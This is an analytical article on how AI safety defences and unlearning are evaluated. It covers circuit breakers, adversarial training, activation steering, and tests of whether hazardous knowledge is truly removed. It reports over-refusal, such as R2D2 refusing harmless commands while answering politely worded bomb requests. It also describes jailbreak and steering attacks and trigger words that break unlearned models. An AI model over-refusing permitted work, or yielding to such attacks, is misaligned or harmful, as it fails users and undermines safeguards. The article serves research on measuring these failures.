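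Llama-3's MMLU score fell by 0.6 points, about one standard error if the two runs count as independent samples. Zou and colleagues describe the drop in capability as less than 1%, which is accurate for MT-Bench and the six-benchmark average but not for HellaSwag, where Llama-3 lost 1.8 points and Mistral lost 2.2. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so those losses are roughly three and four standard errors. In Mistral, small gains on mathematics and other tests offset the loss, so the average did not change.

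### Comparing a model with the wrong baseline

Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them. Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with R2D2, an adversarially trained version of Mistral-7B. R2D2 scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, while the Mistral model listed beside it in their table scored 7.60. A reader could easily attribute the 1.6-point difference to adversarial training.

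Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that R2D2 began as the Mistral-7B base model, which had no training in conversation. The model that scored 7.60 is Mistral's own assistant. The gap therefore reflects both the effect of adversarial training and the difference between two ways of turning a base model into an assistant.

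The other scores confirm that the comparison is unreliable. R2D2 scored 61.3% on MMLU, 2.2 points above the Mistral assistant, but adversarial training would not plausibly have added the subject knowledge that MMLU tests. R2D2's six-benchmark average was 4.2 points lower, and about 3.6 of those points came from one test, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The circuit-breaker paper's text gives R2D2's decline on MT-Bench as "over 8%", but the gap in its table is 21%. An 8% fall to 6.00 would imply a starting score of about 6.5, so the text may use a more closely matched baseline than the table does.

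A matched baseline would start from the same base model and receive the same ordinary fine-tuning, but without the attacks. The circuit-breaker results nearly meet this standard, since each altered model started as the model in the column to its left. They lack only a control given the same extra training on harmless conversations without the rerouting loss.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the extra fine-tuning alone made a model more robust. They trained Gemma, a small open model from Google, with one of their methods but without any attacks. It became no more robust, so the protection had come from the attacks.

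### Why letter-scored MMLU cannot detect over-refusal

R2D2 trains a model on attacks made of real text, and finding each one takes thousands of passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues instead attack the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Over ten steps, they adjust the embeddings of a harmful prompt to make a chosen harmful reply more likely, keeping the total change within a set limit. They then train the model to give a fixed refusal to the altered prompt and to avoid the harmful reply. One of their two methods also trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it does not learn to refuse everything. Their approach used at least 299 times less computation than R2D2 and also protected against attacks written in real text.

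One study of adversarial training used MMLU as one measure of how much the training reduced general ability, with 100 questions per subject to save computation. Varying the strength of the attack and of the training on Gemma produced models ranging from highly robust ones with no useful ability left to less robust ones that scored slightly above the original on MMLU. MMLU could therefore detect a severe loss of capability, but not over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests.

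Letter scoring always records an answer, even when the model would refuse to give one. Suppose that, after a harmless question, a model gives a 97% probability to "Sorry", 0.2% to B and 0.1% to each of the other three letters. In conversation it would refuse, but the scoring program records B because B is the most probable of the four letters. A model that refused every question in conversation could therefore keep its full MMLU score.

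The usual MMLU prompt also lacks the chat template, the markers that show where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Refusal training mostly uses that template. Xhonneux and colleagues object that researchers were testing safety with the template and capability without it, although users can't switch between the two.

This combination can hide failures like those of R2D2. The model refused the request "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely whether it could tell one. It also refused a blunt request for bomb-building instructions but answered the polite version. The harmful examples in its training data were mostly commands, and it had apparently learned to reject commands. This did not show up in its MMLU score, and MT-Bench, which does use the template, contains too few blunt commands to have exposed it. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands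 in the style of the harmful ones and counted refusals by hand. R2D2 refused far more of them than their own models did.

Zou and colleagues tested over-refusal on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For the models with circuit breakers, they counted both recognisable apologies and garbled replies as refusals, which was sensible because a triggered circuit breaker often makes a model produce nonsense. With circuit breakers, Llama-3's refusals rose from 11 requests (2.2%) to 31 (6.2%), an increase of about three standard errors. Mistral's rose from 10 to 17, which could be chance. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests. Llama-3 therefore refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as before, while its MMLU score fell by 0.6 points.

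XSTest, the best-known test of over-refusal, includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Zou and colleagues put XSTest in the retain set, so the model trained on its questions. This may well have reduced over-refusal, but a good XSTest score would no longer be independent evidence of a reduction, so WildChat was the better choice for the evaluation.

MMLU would be almost useless for measuring the side effects of another defence in the same paper. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to read Llama-3's activations and stop the reply when it detected harmful content. They set its threshold so that it rejected 6.2% of the WildChat requests, the same share as the circuit breakers. Across five attack conditions, average attack success fell from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The classifier does not change the model's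 weights and acts only on written replies, so a letter-scored MMLU result would be the same with or without it, however many harmless replies it stopped.

Researchers can instead have the model write its answers to MMLU questions inside the chat template and count the refusals, as Xhonneux and colleagues did in an additional test. Pan and Wang also counted the MMLU questions that their system wrongly refused. Counting refusals fixes the scoring, but few MMLU questions outside subjects such as virology and computer security resemble harmful requests. A low refusal rate on MMLU is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles borderline requests, where over-refusal is most likely.

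### Steering and reasoning models

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It can make a model more or less safe. When Zou and colleagues steered the original Llama-3 away from refusing, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 12.4% to 91.2%. With circuit breakers in place, the same attack succeeded 8.7% of the time.

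Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) uses steering to suppress unwanted traits such as sycophancy and checks for side effects with MMLU. Steering against a trait while the model answered questions lowered MMLU scores, and stronger steering lowered them more. Steering during fine-tuning, to keep the model from acquiring the trait, preserved the scores better. MMLU is more informative here than it is for refusals, because steering acts on every activation, including those that determine the answer letter. Each score applies only to the steering strength tested, so a paper that reports the benefit at one strength and the MMLU score at another has not measured how much general ability the model loses when it gains that benefit.

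*Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training made reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, less harmful but also less accurate on reasoning problems. Letter-scored MMLU is a poor test for this loss because the model does no working. A model that had stopped checking its steps, or that cut its reasoning short, could still give the right letter to a question that needs only recall.

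## Lost harmless knowledge and remaining hazardous knowledge

Unlearning papers that report both WMDP and MMLU usually conclude that the model kept its harmless knowledge, because its MMLU score held steady, and lost its hazardous knowledge, because its WMDP score fell to the level of guessing. Researchers have since found models for which one or the other conclusion is false, even though the scores were correct.

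### Searching for lost knowledge

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards. They called these losses knowledge holes and excluded any question answerable from the forget set. One model they tested was the Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released after applying RMU. Its MMLU score had fallen from 58.5% to 57.4%, and its MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 6.96.

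The first test used harmless, open-ended questions that a language model wrote around five keywords from each of 200 biology texts in the forget set. After filtering, 105 questions remained. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 after it, and the number of answers graded 1, which usually meant gibberish or an unfinished reply, rose from 0 to 48 (45.7%).

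For the second test, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A valid question earned the full reward of 10 if the reply was gibberish and less if the reply was better, while an invalid question earned nothing. Extra rewards for variety discouraged this model from repeating one successful question. The researchers kept the 1,627 questions that earned a 10, removed those that were invalid or overlapped with the forget set, and thinned out near-duplicates until 75 were left. The unlearned model got the lowest grade on 74 of the 75, while the original model's average grade was 7.7.

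The search kept only questions that had already made the unlearned model fail, so the 98.7% doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use. The search does show that such questions exist and that the original model could answer them. The 45.7% is more informative because those questions were chosen without looking at the unlearned model's replies, but it applies only to questions written around words from the forget set.

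Some of the loss may also have been intended. The filter compared each question with the 200 sampled texts, but RMU used a larger collection, so a question could pass the filter even if another text in that collection contained the answer. The searched questions for RMU were also close in meaning to the first set, so they are weak evidence of damage far from biology. Even so, one question the model failed was a general one about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, which few people would want a model to forget.

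Ko and colleagues ran the same tests on Mistral-7B after three other methods had removed harmful advice about drugs, weapons and similar topics. Ranking the methods by MMLU loss did not match ranking them by damage on adjacent questions. After LLMU, the model lost 2.3 points on MMLU and got the lowest grade on 38.5% of the adjacent questions. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drift, it lost 1.9 points but got the lowest grade on 75.2%. After a version of negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the unwanted text as an example of what not to write, it gained 0.1 points and got the lowest grade on 31.7%.

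Ko and colleagues tried two ways to restore the lost answers in the LLMU model. In one, they trained the unlearned model on the questions they had found, using either good answers or the original model's output probabilities as targets. In the other, they added found questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, for three rounds. Grades in the table are averages out of 10.

| Model | Harmful replies on the forget set | Adjacent questions | Newly searched questions |
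|---|---|---|---|
| After LLMU | 0% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Trained on good answers | 10% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Trained to match the original model | 90% | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| Unlearned again, round 1 | 0% | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Unlearned again, round 2 | 0% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Unlearned again, round 3 | 0% | 4.7 | 1.1 |

Matching the original model fixed the most failures but brought back nearly all the harmful replies. Repeating the unlearning kept harmful replies at zero, but each new search found new failures. After the second round, the model did worse on the adjacent questions than before any repair, although the retain set included 100 of them.

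### A hazardous word in a harmless question

With a small change, MMLU itself can expose some of this damage. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that occurs often in the WMDP forget set. Zephyr-7B's accuracy dropped by 12% without unlearning and by 27% after RMU. The paper does not state whether these are percentage points or shares of the original score, but it describes the RMU result as near-random, which fits percentage points. In college biology the drops were 2% and 20%.

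Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with nine methods in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. RSV is a variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the original activation. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the unwanted text, and SimNPO is a simplified NPO. The endings KL and MSE mark two ways of penalising drift on harmless text. The first two columns give accuracy, and the third gives the published fall as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. The last column gives results for a remedy described below.

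| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2" | Relative fall | With "SARS-CoV-2", after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 19.0% | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 30.2% | 56.6 |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 | 20.8% | 56.4 |
| NPO+KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 50.9% | 48.0 |
| NPO+MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 27.8% | 46.3 |
| DPO+KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 31.8% | 47.1 |
| DPO+MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 58.4% | 56.0 |
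| SimNPO+KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 44.4% | 41.9 |
| SimNPO+MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 47.9% | 52.5 |

For the first three methods, the published drops differ by two or three points from those the accuracies imply, but the pattern is the same. These models had lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points on the ordinary exam. When one irrelevant option was added, DPO+MSE's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The original model did slightly better than before, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as an answer to a question about, say, algebra. The same model's 12% drop in the earlier experiment remains unexplained.

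Dang and colleagues compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a planted trigger that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears. RMU's training cannot separate the dangerous content of a passage from the words in it, so the model also learns to produce the meaningless target vector in response to the words. A single such word can then disrupt the model's response to an otherwise harmless question. If this is right, a longer target vector (a larger c in RMU's forget loss) should make the model more fragile, and Dang and colleagues found that pattern in their tests of RMU and its variants.

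Their remedy, random noise augmentation, changes the harmless half of the training. For RMU, the retain loss becomes

L_retain = average over tokens of ‖h_new − (h_old + δ)‖²

where δ is a small random vector drawn from a normal distribution with variance ν. Because the target on harmless text is now slightly blurred, the model becomes less sensitive to small disturbances of its activations, including those that a forget-set word causes. If the word's disturbance is also random, with variance η, they estimate the probability that the noise-trained model resists its effect as

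1/2 − (1/π) · arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + r)]

Here r measures how much more sensitive the model's loss is with the word present than without it. More noise raises the probability, but never above one half, and in the experiments too much noise lowered accuracy again. The derivation assumes that the disturbance is small, which is questionable for a method that pushes activations towards a large vector. The experimental results are therefore better evidence than the formula.

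Those results are good but uneven. Adaptive RMU recovered almost completely, while RMU recovered only about five of the points it had lost. Average WMDP accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.3 points across the methods, which means the models forgot slightly less of the hazardous knowledge. A more serious drawback is that the noise-trained models regained that knowledge faster under further training.

### Forget and retain questions that are too far apart

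An unlearned model can do well on both WMDP and MMLU by telling the two kinds of question apart. Thaker and colleagues found an extreme case in ECO, a method that uses a classifier to decide which questions to disrupt. Its developers had trained the classifier on test questions. The classifier relied on the word "college", which the testing software includes in the subject line of some MMLU questions. When Thaker and colleagues removed that line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they surveyed, 82% used separate forget and retain questions.

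Real questions often belong to both groups. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine, an ordinary medical question about a toxin that could be used as a weapon. Their benchmark, BLUR, tests this overlap by combining a question from the forget set with a harmless one, such as a question about Euler's theorem, and measuring how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question remains after unlearning.

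After WMDP unlearning, that overlap was 69% to 84% lower for the joined questions than for the same harmless questions alone, across five methods. With gradient ascent, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. But Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's overlap on joined questions, and it might also reword or shorten its answer when given two questions. Perplexity did rise more for the unlearned models than for the original, which suggests that unlearning caused part of the decline.

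BLUR also extends the "SARS-CoV-2" experiment by drawing the inserted words from a list of forget-set terms. Accuracy again fell sharply for RMU, but it held steady or improved for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods had made the inserted terms so improbable that the model could easily rule them out. Dang and colleagues, however, found that NPO models lost more accuracy than RMU models. The two groups used different words and training settings, so the evidence does not yet support a ranking of methods. Three separate experiments do support the narrower finding that RMU is vulnerable.

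Hazardous material earlier in a conversation can also impair a model's later answers. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026), a simulated user asked a model several questions, confirmed or corrected each answer, and then asked a final MMLU question. The table gives accuracy on that final question when the earlier ones were multiple-choice.

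| Model | No earlier turns | After WMDP biology | After sociology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 57.4 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 55.2 | 23.0 | 60.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 55.2 | 55.8 | 56.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 54.3 | 25.3 | 55.4 |

A standard MMLU run would have shown a loss of one or two points for both RMU models, but after a few questions on hazardous biology, they scored near chance on every other subject too. A developer might accept that if only attackers asked such questions, but a student who moved from virology to history in one conversation could trigger the same failure. The models trained to unlearn with gradient ascent and NPO scored between 23% and 30% on MMLU even without earlier questions in the conversation, so they add little evidence about what a stable score can miss.

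### Why low WMDP and steady MMLU do not show removal

A steady MMLU score rules out a generally broken model. Gradient ascent caused that failure in *CALIBURN* and in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). But the two scores cannot distinguish a model that lacks hazardous knowledge from one that has it but does not show it. For example, ICCU, the rule-based refusal system by Pan and Wang, does not change the weights, so all of the model's knowledge about weapons remains.

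Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Suppose the fact to forget is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those that would have resulted had the other year been correct. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

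where Y is the correct answer, θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

The study tested gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set), RMU, and training on incorrect answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. To make the comparison fair, it set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5% of its starting value. It then measured how much accuracy could be recovered on facts that the recovery test did not disclose, so any recovered accuracy had to come from information still in the weights.

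For knowledge from pretraining, including a reduced version of WMDP, every method left at least 88% recoverable. This figure is the unlearned model's accuracy after the test divided by the original model's accuracy after the same test. It is easy to misread because a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would count as a recovery of 42%, and a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. If unlearning had lowered the score from 60% to 25%, about 28 of the 35 lost points would have come back, which is still 79% of the loss.

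The hidden knowledge survived even when Deeb and Roger went beyond the 5% limit. They applied RMU so strongly that retained accuracy fell to 25%, yet recovered accuracy on a set of historical dates stayed high. Even a collapse in MMLU accuracy therefore doesn't prove that unlearning removed the targeted knowledge.

Results differed for facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. On randomly invented birthdays, recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods but stayed high for RMU. Studies that unlearn invented biographies may therefore make a method look more thorough than it would be on real hazardous knowledge, which models acquire in pretraining. The test is also limited by its small evaluation sets, which had 157 questions each, and low recovery would not prove that the knowledge was removed, since a different test might recover it.

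In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues warn that "benchmarking on only WMDP may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Dang and colleagues list the paper among the studies in which unlearned knowledge returned after further training. Thaker and colleagues quote the warning and name four later papers that evaluated unlearning on WMDP alone.

Suppression can still be useful. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that the information be hard enough to reach, although they doubt that anyone can measure that reliably. Whether suppression is enough depends on who controls the weights, since a company that serves a model through its own website can prevent outsiders from retraining it, but a developer who publishes the weights can't. Even without retraining, single-question tests may overstate the protection. In the study of conversations, Llama-3 unlearned with NPO scored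 24.9% on WMDP biology at first and 47.8% in a second turn that gave no information about which answers were right. The model unlearned with RMU stayed at 27%. Pan and Wang suspect that it stayed there because it was rigid, since it changed its answer only 18% of the time when told the answer was wrong, while the original model almost always changed its answer.

### Better evidence of what a model lost

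WMDP's questions also match its forget set less closely than its use as a benchmark suggests. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether at least one longer word from each correct answer appeared anywhere in the forget texts. One did for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. The check is crude, since an answer made up of numbers or short commands could fail even if the forget texts covered it. But if the model learned much of the tested knowledge from other texts, removing the influence of the forget texts would not lower its cybersecurity accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing. A method that reaches 25% has probably suppressed the topic more broadly.

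Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue against calling this unlearning. They reserve the word for a model that is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forget set, and they classify WMDP as a test of suppressed capability. Under their definition, a model can score too low on WMDP. A retrained model might still answer some questions correctly by reasoning from the rest of its training data, so a model that fails all of them would not match it.

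They also propose testing derived capabilities, which are skills that a model learned from the forget set but can use well beyond it. Suppose a developer trained a model on someone else's worked mathematics without permission and must undo the effect. The model might fail every problem in that collection and still solve other hard problems because of what it learned there. A test of derived capabilities would use new problems and compare the model's results with those of a retrained model.

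Retraining a large model for every test would cost too much, but the smaller models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered and unfiltered data could serve as a reference. Researchers could apply unlearning to the model trained on unfiltered data and check whether it then behaves like the one trained on filtered data, both on WMDP and on related harmless subjects.

To find lost harmless knowledge, Ko and colleagues recommend searching each unlearned model for its own failures instead of reusing a fixed test. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict, before unlearning, which forget sets will damage which other knowledge. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares a model's internal features before and after RMU to predict which subjects it will do worse on. Such predictions could help testers choose questions, but they would still have to ask the unlearned model those questions to confirm the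 damage.

Measurements of the weights alone are harder to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared a weight-based measure with test scores for twelve unlearned versions of Qwen3-32B. Eleven matched or slightly exceeded the original model's accuracy on WMDP, so that test showed no forgetting. For six of those eleven, the weight-based measure still indicated mostly collateral change. The paper does not settle whether the tests missed real damage or the weights changed without affecting behaviour.

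Yoon and colleagues' standard can also miss dangerous abilities. If a model retrained without the forget set could still help with a weapon because it had learned enough from harmless texts, an unlearned model with the same ability would meet the standard. A developer trying to prevent misuse would still need to test for that ability directly.
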